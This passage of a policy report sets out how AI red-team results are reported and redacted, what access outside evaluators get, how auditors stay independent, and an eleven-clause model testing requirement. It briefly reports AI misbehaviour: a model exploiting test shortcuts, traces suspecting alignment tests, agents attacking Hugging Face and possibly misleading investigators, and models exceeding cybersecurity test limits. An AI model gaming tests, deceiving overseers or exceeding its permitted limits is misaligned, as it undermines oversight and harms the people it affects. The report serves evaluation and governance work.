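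How much a test report should withhold depends on the threat. The chatbot company can safely publish most of its fraud findings, because a fraudster learns little from reading that some bank scams got through. For biological weapons, even naming a virus in a test question may reveal too much. McCaslin and colleagues show that an example can still be useful with such details removed. Their redacted question omits the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced, but readers can see that it asks for genetic targets, laboratory steps and a way to check the result, so they can judge how hard the task is and whether it resembles a real threat.

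ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need every detail to fix its model. In internal red-teaming, the developer already has the details, so the most sensitive version of the report can go to a few specialists with security clearance, or with equivalent vetting if the material isn't classified.

| Reader | What the reader receives | What the company leaves out |
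|---|---|---|
| Public | All nine items, results for each threat model, severe failures in general terms, and a list of redactions with reasons | Working attacks, dangerous technical details, private test questions |
| Regulator | The test plan and every change to it, full results, checks on the judge, staff disagreements, and the company's answer to each finding | The text of the most dangerous attacks and answers |
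| Cleared specialists | Transcripts, attacks and answers, read on a secure system | Nothing that bears on the finding |

The regulator's version should be detailed enough to show where tests gave conflicting results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of information that developers could share with outside evaluators. At the lowest level, a developer only makes assertions about its internal tests, including any conflicting results. At the highest, it shares full reports with methods and thresholds, red-team transcripts and its analysis of the safeguards. A regulator who receives only assertions would have little more evidence than the public.

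The company can save work by writing the most detailed of the three versions first and removing material to make the other two. Evaluation Cards already presents the same records in one form for researchers and another for policymakers. Researchers see which settings are missing, while policymakers read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The revised paragraph about fraud reveals that attacks work better in Portuguese than in English, which is useful to a fraudster until the company fixes the problem. The public version could say that 4 per cent of goals were achieved in one language and 14 per cent in the other, and name the languages after the fix. The regulator would get the names immediately.

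### Redaction as a hiding place

A company that is allowed to redact dangerous details from a test report could also redact embarrassing ones. Suppose its red team gets usable help with a biological weapon from a model on 9 per cent of the goals it tests, and the company redacts the figure "for security reasons". Publishing the attack would be dangerous, but the percentage wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A simple rule would let companies redact how an attack works but not how often it worked, how severe the result was or what they did about it. There will be exceptions, since news that a model is easy to misuse could attract people to it before a repair is ready. In those cases the company could delay publishing the figure until a fixed date.

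Companies can hide a high success rate without redacting anything. Suppose the team tested four threats with equal numbers of goals, and the success rate was 9 per cent for biology and 1 per cent for each of the other three. The company could truthfully report an average of 3 per cent, or leave out the biology test altogether. Reporting each threat separately prevents the averaging, and a dated test plan held by the regulator would show that a test is missing.

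McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that presented safety evidence selectively. In the early 2000s the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, exposing many patients to a higher risk of heart disease. For AI, they propose attestation, in which a developer that withholds a detail shows it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the model report. Under STREAM, the developer then gets the same credit as if it had published the detail.

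Attestation works only if the outsider sees enough evidence to disagree with the company. If she reads only the company's summary, she can't check whether it is accurate. For the biology test, she would need the transcripts, the original test plan and the expertise to recognise a workable protocol. In her statement, she should say what she saw, how long she had, and whether each redaction protected the public or only the company. She also needs the right to publish a reservation without the company's approval.

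## Who outside the company should check, and with what access?

An outside reviewer who approves a redaction has checked only that part of the report. Readers who doubt the rest may want the reviewer to red-team the model again, review the company's tests, or check whether the company kept its promises. Each job needs different skills and a different kind of access.

### Three outside jobs

Suppose the chatbot company reports that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons. An external evaluator would test that claim by trying to get such help from the model. A reviewer would read the company's test plan, transcripts and statistics and decide whether they support the claim. An auditor would check whether the company had run the tests it promised in its safety framework, which is roughly what Illinois's SB 315 will require from 2028.

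Testing the model requires the scarcest experts, people who both understand a danger and know how to attack models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the specialised workforce is probably a few hundred full-time staff, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes.

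A reviewer also has to know the subject, but she doesn't need to know how to jailbreak a model, and she can read in days what took others weeks to produce. An auditor can do much of her work with ordinary auditing skills and hire a specialist to check technical promises.

Reviewers can rerun a test or study its design. Rerunning it may reveal a bug in the scoring program, but a badly designed test will mislead them just as it misled the company. Reviewers who study the design may notice that questions about bioweapons cover only textbook microbiology, but they won't find the bug. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers who mainly rerun tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The fraud test in the previous section, with 9 per cent of goals achieved against a limit of 10, would be an obvious candidate.

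Outside assessors can sometimes review a company's test more easily than they can repeat it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

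Developers also hire outsiders to add skills or staff to their own teams, but customers shouldn't count that as an outside check, because the company still directs the work.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Failures that any customer could cause | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Dangerous skills behind the refusals | Whether the real safeguards would hold |
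| Reasoning traces | Signs that the model suspects a test or underperforms on purpose | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Word probabilities and further training | Rare answers, and skills that retraining brings out | Behaviour that only the model's internals reveal |
| Full model internals | Hidden behaviour that no prompt has triggered | How the company uses and guards the model |
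| Staff and documents | Gaps between policy and practice | Models or records that the company conceals |

Evaluators who see only a model's answers, and not its reasoning traces (the written record of its intermediate steps), can be more reassured by a good result than the evidence justifies. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, so it didn't appear to be hiding its abilities. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples did.

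Access to a model's word probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Suppose a model starts its reply to a scam request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the replies would need about 30,000 tries without a "Sure" to rule out a higher rate. If she can see the probability the model gives each possible first word, she can read off 0.0001 after one request. She still has to check whether a reply that begins with "Sure" contains a usable scam.

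Full access to a model's internals, or "white-box" access, lets an evaluator alter the model's internal activity directly. In models that anyone can download, such methods have revealed harmful behaviour that prompts missed. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* noted that no external evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model.

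The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define it precisely. The paper proposes three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Versions with fewer safeguards, and reasoning traces | Basic facts about training and internal tests; at least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
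| AL2 | Also word probabilities and further training | Also detailed test methods; at least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also full internals | Also full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

The paper matches these levels to the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but the AI Office could interpret the code differently.

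One kind of access can't fully replace another. An evaluator with deep access but only a week may have to rely on existing tests, because she has no time to design new ones or rerun those that fail. Access to the model's word probabilities saves her some time, but the company's training records are of little use if she can't finish reading them.

### How much access companies have given

The Future of Life Institute compared external testing of eight companies' models from 2025. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

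| Company | External evaluators | Longest access before release | Publication by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not stated | After company review |
| OpenAI | Nine, including METR and SecureBio | Two to three weeks | After company approval, or freely for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Not stated; the company writes the reports |
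| xAI | Unnamed | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not stated | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | – | – |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* infers from the code that evaluators should get at least twenty business days, or four weeks. Only xAI clearly gave an evaluator that long. Some leading developers were giving much less time. Anthropic's evaluators, for example, had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the paper.

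The timing of external tests can matter as much as their duration. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 ended after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff, too late to inform that decision.

OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to get written approval before they publish findings about an unreleased model, including anything the model wrote. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons, and METR and Apollo have published reports under this system. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked or softened other reports. A contract could let the developer remove dangerous details and correct errors without letting it veto the conclusion.

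### What an evaluator's report should establish

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks external evaluators to state which claim a test supports: what the model can do with strong elicitation, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model. Each claim needs a different test. For example, an evaluator who wants to compare two chatbots fairly gives them the same tools and budget, but those tools may suit one of them badly, and the results would then understate what it could do for a determined fraudster.

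Evaluators should also check whether the model completed the tasks as intended. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from shortcuts that exploited the test, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours.

The advice also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure it:

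expected cost per success = cost per try / success rate

If an attack on the chatbot costs £1 a try and works 2 per cent of the time, a usable scam costs £50 on average. In the earlier example, each fraudster the chatbot helped took an extra £6,000 from victims, so a 2 per cent success rate would hardly deter anyone.

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators is useful, though OpenAI also makes the models they test. It asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own software for AI agents, because customers are likely to use it. That makes the test more realistic, but evaluators who rely only on the developer's tools and advice may miss the same problems the developer does.

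### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly than SB 315 does. An audit in their sense includes testing models, checking the developer's evidence and examining how the company makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and call their own cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can catch | What they may miss | Rough cost |
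|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless work and selective results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
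| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In their view, every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced companies should soon aim for AAL-2. As of January 2026, a few assessments had reached AAL-1, and the top two levels weren't yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company mainly because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. An evaluator might establish that the public chatbot rarely writes scams, while the company sells a business version with weaker filters or gives the chatbot a new tool the following week. They therefore want each audit to list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change.

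The proposal has more than 40 contributors, several from organisations that already do this kind of work and would gain from more demand for it. A higher level also cannot make up for a weak safety framework.

### Six days at OpenAI

A case from August 2026 shows how demanding an outside check can be, and how hard it is to keep independent. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

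*California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the records covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Three people reading for eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds for each message. The researchers instead used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although a version of that model had taken part in the incident. They couldn't rule out that it had lied or deliberately misled them. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that this reliance could weaken the investigation.

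METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits to use its models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered.

None of this shows that the findings were wrong. The investigators disclosed the arrangement and stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. But unlike cash, credits can buy only the use of the company's own models. With $400,000 in cash, the team could have had another developer's model read the same messages, then examined by hand the cases where the two models disagreed. OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process confidential records, so running a downloadable model on a secure computer might have been more acceptable.

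### Who pays and who chooses

OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend on an evaluator's results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if her report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had good reason not to upset the energy company Enron because it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it.

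Other professions consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for several auditors to stay below those thresholds. If three auditors shared 12 developers equally, each developer would provide a quarter of its auditor's fees.

| Arrangement | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
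|---|---|---|
| All developers pay a levy into a shared fund | No developer pays its own evaluator | The industry may gain control of the fund or keep it too small |
| A regulator draws the evaluator at random from a qualified list | The developer can't pick a lenient one | The list may hold only one or two people with the right skills |
| Evaluators rotate after a few releases | Nobody can count on a client for ever | Each newcomer has to learn the company's systems |
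| An insurer pays | The payer loses money if the evaluator understates the risk | Many insurers may refuse to cover AI harms |

A levy needn't be large. Two AAL-1 audits a year at the top of the estimated range would cost $1.2 million, or 0.24 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. But a levy alone wouldn't make evaluators independent if developers could still choose them.

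Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on other ways of paying auditors and don't recommend one. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat were audited for pollution. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

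The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be credited to random assignment alone. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also easier than rechecking a red team's findings, because the pollution limit is a number and the instrument is standard. For AI, random assignment would work best for audits of promises and reviews of test methods, where more people are qualified. For tests of biological weapons risks, a regulator may be able to arrange no more than rotation among two or three teams, much as banks must periodically use external testers.

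Even when someone else pays the evaluator, the company also keeps some control because it grants access. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee can still fail to complete her tests if her account arrives late or limits her to a few requests a minute. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can.

### Certified verifiers and official experts

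In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that begin to settle who is qualified to audit AI. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to certify organisations that can verify AI models independently, the same date that Illinois's audit duty begins. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

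CIO Dive reported that the new framework will help businesses find assessors. Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology told the publication that this was a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits", and that audits work best against a defined set of expectations. OpenAI would have preferred a federal requirement but called the laws a step in the right direction.

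Certification can make it harder for a developer to claim that it found nobody qualified. It doesn't supply the missing test method, so the agency will need other evidence of competence. It could ask applicants to attack a model in which it has planted weaknesses and count how many they find. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that inspects the auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation.

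A panel of 60 scientific experts appointed by the EU began work on 1 June 2026, according to The Next Web. At least 80 per cent of members must come from the EU or associated European countries, with no more than three from any one country. If a general-purpose model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" that activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

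Developers neither pay nor choose these experts, which avoids much of the conflict in the METR case. The panel can raise an alert and seek documents, but it still needs someone to pay for the testers, computing power and time an evaluation requires.

### Researchers nobody invited

An invited evaluator cannot test some safeguards well. For example, a fraudster might open five accounts and use each to request one harmless-looking part of a scam. To find out whether the chatbot company would notice, a researcher has to behave like an ordinary customer, because the company might treat her accounts differently if it knew they were hers. She may then break the terms of service, lose her accounts or face a lawsuit.

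A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who do such work in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want it to protect them from both legal action and account suspensions if they follow disclosed rules, report weaknesses responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of this on their websites without waiting for a law, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

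The danger is that a fraudster who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. The conditions help distinguish the two, because a real researcher can show what she did with her findings. She could also file a dated plan with a regulator beforehand as evidence of good faith, without alerting the company.

Hired auditors may need some protection from lawsuits too. A small firm could refuse to examine the riskiest models if it might be sued because an honest report lowered the developer's share price. But broad protection could leave victims with nobody to sue, so Brundage and colleagues would limit it to auditors who follow good practice.

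### Secrets and delay

Developers have legitimate secrets to protect. An evaluator who can retrain a model or inspect its filters may learn how to defeat them. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and full access to its internals might let someone reconstruct parts of it. Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry know-how from one to another, even by accident.

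*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a controlled interface. Her account can expire automatically, the developer can log every file she opens, and she can read the most sensitive documents in a room at the company. These precautions take staff time, and some newer technical tools aren't ready for large models. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure hardware with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

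In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Such tests sometimes run with lowered safeguards. Evaluators therefore need secure facilities, and the Frontier Model Forum reasonably expects them to prove that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. A small evaluator that can't afford its own facility could work at a government institute or on the developer's premises.

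Evaluators also have secrets, such as private test questions. The EU code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission.

Delay is harder to avoid. Twenty business days is a long time in a competitive market, and the model may change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. The company can reduce the delay by starting the external test on an early version while it does its own testing, then giving the evaluator a few days with the final version to repeat the attacks that worked. In the earlier fraud example, a two-week delay cost £3 million in lost sales. At that rate, a four-week external test that overlaps with three weeks of internal testing would add one week and cost £1.5 million. Standard contracts and a single contact at the company would save more time, because evaluators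 and developers now negotiate most terms from scratch.

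## What would a workable requirement say, clause by clause?

Evaluators and developers would have less to negotiate if the law stated what a test must include. Three published templates already cover most of what the law would need to say.

### Three templates

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's voluntary risk management framework to foundation models. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, includes a short list of minimum steps. A developer should set limits on risk, list foreseeable misuse, have red teams attack the model and use the results when deciding whether to go ahead. It should also track serious risks, even those nobody can measure yet. For the most advanced models, Barrett and colleagues suggest a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failure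 and the level of risk the developer considers unacceptable. They also want red teams to attack the final version again, because late training can introduce new weaknesses.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) address the regulator instead in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. They ask for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all three of which the EU's code of practice later required. They also ask for portability, meaning that another organisation can easily run the same test on its own equipment. They propose a task force of independent researchers to publish standards for all four, update them about every 12 months and vet outside evaluators.

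METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that a developer could fill in and publish as its own. METR based it mainly on the EU code and California's SB 53. The November 2025 version lists the events that call for a new test and gives testers at least 20 business days by default. METR says it doesn't believe the text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

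All three templates call for subject experts, serious efforts at elicitation and enough documentation for someone else to check the work. They differ most on who sets the standard. The Berkeley profile and METR's template let the developer set its own limits, though Barrett and colleagues also want those limits to reflect what society considers unacceptable. Paskov and colleagues would have an independent body control the test methods. The templates also differ on the amount of work. Barrett and colleagues cite a guideline of more than 100 hours of expert time on a subject. Once a model reaches METR's danger level for biological and chemical weapons, the developer must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request.

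Companies' own policies are weakest on elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. All 12 cover accountability and future updates, nine cover the timing of tests and the conditions for halting a release, and only seven cover elicitation.

### Eleven clauses

The following text combines parts of the templates with the rules and safeguards discussed earlier. No government has adopted it, and its numbers are only starting points.

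> **1. Coverage.** These duties apply to any foundation model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or that matches such a model on the regulator's light tests. The developer must meet them before anyone except the model's builders and testers uses the model.

The clause uses the EU's computing threshold, and the light tests catch capable models that fall below it. It counts the developer's other staff as users, so the company can't use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone tests it. The duties depend on who uses the model, so a developer can't avoid them by calling a launch a "preview" or a new model an "update".

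> **2. Threat models.** The developer must write a threat model for each serious harm the model could foreseeably cause, and give reasons if it leaves out weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or large-scale fraud and manipulation.

Red teams seldom find harms that nobody asked them to look for, and written exclusions give outsiders something specific to dispute. For example, METR leaves radiological weapons out of its danger level because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain. Developers shouldn't exclude a risk because it is too hard to measure, since Barrett and colleagues recommend qualitative methods for such risks until better ones exist. Developers are most likely to evade the requirement by assuming a weak attacker, such as a novice who gives up after one refusal, so an outside specialist should sign each threat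 model.

> **3. Plan and decision rule.** Before the main test, the developer must send the regulator a dated plan that fixes the goals, the attempts, the judge, the number of human checks, the calculation and the result that will delay the release.

The plan should prevent a convenient choice of measure and state where the judge's error rates come from. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a developer needs to justify using one set of error rates for several models. A developer could still run the whole test in private and then write a plan that the model is sure to pass, so the regulator should get a log of every earlier run. The developer can choose a generous limit for ordinary harms, but it has to commit to that limit before the test and publish it later.

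> **4. Effort.** For each threat model, experts must spend a combined minimum of 100 hours trying to get the model to produce the harm, using the tools, money and further training that a realistic attacker could obtain. They must continue beyond 100 hours while their results are still improving.

The 100 hours are a minimum because a fixed number suits some threats badly. METR's template has a similar stopping rule for agents, which testers run until performance levels off or the computing costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. The easiest way to evade the clause is to fill the hours with routine prompts, which a chart of results against hours would help to reveal. If the line is flat from the first hour, either the model is very robust or the testers weren't trying, and an outsider can read the transcripts to find out which.

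> **5. Competence.** Each team must include someone with proven expertise in the threat and someone with proven skill in attacking AI models. If a developer can't find them through a public search lasting 20 business days, it must halve the limit in its plan and accept any qualified team the regulator offers.

Halving the limit specifies how much extra caution to take, which the EU code and METR's template leave open, and gives the developer a reason to search properly for an expert. The regulator should see the terms offered to experts, in case no expert would accept them. For biological weapons, where one failure can be enough to stop a release, a lower limit doesn't replace expert testing, so the developer should restrict the model to vetted customers until an expert has tested it.

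> **6. Severity.** Two people, at least one from outside the company, must grade each confirmed failure from 1 to 4. A single failure at grade 4 stops the release, whatever the success rate.

| Grade | What the model did | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke its rules, but gave the user nothing useful | The developer records it |
| 2 | Gave usable help towards harming a few people | It counts towards the success rate |
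| 3 | Gave usable help towards serious harm to many people, or fell to a universal jailbreak | It also requires a repair and a retest |
| 4 | Gave meaningful help towards killing people on a large scale | The release stops and the regulator hears within a day |

Anthropic has published a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, and notes that developers and governments have not agreed on a common framework. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* treats universal jailbreaks as a particular concern, but warns that a narrow jailbreak can also be dangerous in a high-risk field such as hacking. Its research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

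Grading matters even more for agents, because they act as well as write. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded the actions of agents built on four models, with two defences, in simulated office tasks. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let information leak through a tool it didn't filter. A company under pressure will be tempted to grade a 3 as a 2, so an outside checker should concentrate on the lower grades.

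> **7. Repair and retest.** The developer must repair every failure at grade 3 or 4, let the testers who found it try both the original attacks and new ones on the repaired version, and report every retest, including those the model fails.

A repair may block only the wording that the testers used. The developer may also retest until the model passes by chance. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test designed for 95 per cent confidence, but a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one of five such tests. A full list of retests reveals repeated attempts, and the regulator can demand greater confidence after each failure.

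> **8. New tests.** The developer must run light tests whenever effective compute doubles during training, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools. It must run full tests before release, after any material change, and at least every six months.

Most of these triggers come from METR's template. "Effective" computing also counts improvements in training methods. A run that grew from 10^24 to 10^26 operations would double six times, so the light tests have to be mostly automatic. METR would waive the six-monthly assessment for a model that hasn't changed, but this clause keeps it because attackers improve even if the model doesn't change. To stop a developer from splitting a large change into several "immaterial" ones, the regulator should compare each version with the last fully tested one.

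> **9. Report.** Before release, the developer must send its full results to the regulator and publish a version that omits only what would help an attacker.

Readers need to see ordinary results as well as the examples a company likes best. METR's template therefore includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five is a small sample. If 10 per cent of the answers were graded wrongly, five random ones would include at least one of them only 41 per cent of the time. A company could also redact anything embarrassing, but an outsider's signed statement on each redaction would make that harder.

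> **10. Outside check.** Someone the developer did not choose must recheck at least 60 randomly drawn results and repeat one of the tests.

If 5 per cent of the results are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong result. Rechecking all 60 takes only five hours at five minutes each. A dishonest developer could delete awkward results before the checker draws the sample. To guard against this, the test software can send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each result as it is recorded, so that the regulator can detect any later change or deletion.

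> **11. Review.** Every number and test method in these clauses expires after two years unless the regulator reviews and renews it, but the duties remain in force.

Numerical thresholds go out of date quickly, so they should expire unless the regulator reviews and renews them. In August 2025, METR's template set one danger threshold for AI research at projects that take a human expert at least eight hours. By November the figure was 40 hours. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether such a change corrects an outdated number or just relaxes the rule. Developers' duties should stay in force during the review, since developers would otherwise have a reason to delay it. A busy regulator might renew every threshold without checking it, so it should have to publish the evidence for each one it keeps.

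A developer with three threat models might need about 80 expert-days for one major release. The breakdown is invented, but it shows where the money would go.

| Clause | Expert-days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | 1 | Records of training and first use |
| 2. Threat models | 6 | Two days with a specialist on each |
| 3. Plan | 5 | Statistics and 200 human checks of the judge |
| 4. Effort | 38 | 300 hours of attacks |
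| 5. Competence | 2 | The search for testers |
| 6. Severity | 4 | Reading and grading failures |
| 7. Repair and retest | 5 | Checking the repaired version |
| 8. New tests | 4 | Supervising the light tests |
| 9. Report | 5 | Writing both versions |
| 10. Outside check | 10 | Mostly repeating one test |
| 11. Review | 0 | The regulator does the work |

At £1,000 a day, that comes to £80,000, plus computing and the engineers' time for repairs.

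### A mid-sized developer applies the clauses

Suppose the chatbot company, now a mid-sized developer, is preparing version 4.0. It writes threat models for biological weapons, hacking and fraud. It leaves out loss of control because the model can't yet complete long tasks on its own, and the company's specialist agrees.

The biology test goes well. The company removed hazardous biology from the training data, as METR's template suggests, and even the version with the fewest safeguards scores far below the models that METR uses to mark its danger level. In their 100 hours, the experts produce nothing above grade 2. On the hacking test, the model solves half of the challenges that would take an expert two hours. METR's danger level is eight hours, and the company's plan treats anything above four hours as too close to that level.

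For fraud, a program starts 3,000 conversations, each with a different goal drawn at random. If the chatbot refuses, the program rewords its request up to ten times. The judge marks each conversation once. The plan requires 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

The company first has fraud investigators check 200 of the judge's marks from practice runs. It follows Lee and colleagues' suggestion to use a small pilot, with about ten checks of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest. The final set has 40 real successes and 160 real failures. Many of the successes come from a version with fewer safeguards, because 200 random conversations with version 4.0 would probably contain only about seven successes. The judge correctly marks 36 of the 40 successes (a TPR of 0.9) and wrongly marks 8 of the 160 failures as successes (an FPR of 0.05).

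The plan uses the decision rule from Feng and colleagues described earlier:

judge's rate at the limit = 0.05 + (0.9 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 9.25%

allowance for uncertainty = 1.645 × √(0.000028 + 0.000006 + 0.000268) = 2.9 percentage points

highest rate that passes = 9.25% − 2.9 points ≈ 6.4%

The three numbers under the square root represent the uncertainty from the 3,000 conversations, the 40 checked successes and the 160 checked failures.

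The judge marks 240 conversations as successes, or 8 per cent. Version 4.0 therefore fails, and the company delays the release. The correction for the judge's mistakes gives a much lower rate:

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 3.5%

This estimate is below the 5 per cent limit, but Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to about 7 per cent. More than nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the 160 checked failures. Running 30,000 conversations instead of 3,000 would reduce the margin of error only from 4.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

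The investigators then read all 240 marked conversations and confirm 95 as real successes. They give 93 of these grade 2 and the other two grade 3. In those two, the chatbot wrote scripts that other software could use to run thousands of scam conversations at once.

Reading the marked conversations also improves the estimate, because it removes the false alarms. The company then has to allow only for the successes that the judge missed. If the judge catches 90 per cent of successes, there were about 106 in all. The rate is again 3.5 per cent, but the interval narrows to roughly 2.7 to 4.3 per cent, so version 4.0 would have met the limit. The company can't switch methods now, however, so version 4.0 fails under the fixed plan even though it was probably under the limit. This is a drawback of clause 3, although here the two grade 3 failures would have delayed the release anyway.

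The engineers add a filter that checks the chatbot's messages for scam scripts. They also try 300 ordinary banking questions to check that the filter doesn't block honest customers, and the chatbot refuses six. The company sends the regulator a new plan that uses the better method. The investigators will read every marked conversation and 300 random unmarked ones. Version 4.1 will pass if a cautious estimate of the success rate is below 5 per cent and nobody finds a grade 3 failure.

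In 3,000 new conversations, the judge marks 170. The investigators confirm 20, all at grade 2, and find no successes among the 300 unmarked ones. Each of the following upper limits has 95 per cent confidence:

successes among marked conversations: 20 found, so up to about 29

successes among the other 2,830: up to 1%, or about 28

cautious total = 57 / 3,000 = 1.9%

The original testers also fail to get another scam script using their old attacks or new ones. Version 4.1 passes, and the next full test is due in six months.

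### Lighter and heavier duties

A start-up with six staff couldn't do all this, and often doesn't need to. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take responsibility for the risks it is best placed to assess. If the start-up turns version 4.1 into a tool for accountants, it can rely on the chatbot company's biology tests, provided it adds no biology training. It knows far more than the chatbot company about invoices and payment fraud, so it should test the tool for risks in those areas itself. It should also rerun the chatbot company's automated attacks, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

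| Duty | Small developer adapting a tested model | Mid-sized developer | Developer near a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Only those its changes affect | All serious threats | All, reviewed by government specialists |
| Minimum expert effort | 20 hours for each | 100 hours for each | Thousands of hours on the relevant safeguards |
| Outside check | 60 results every two years | 60 results and one repeated test per release | A full outside test before release |
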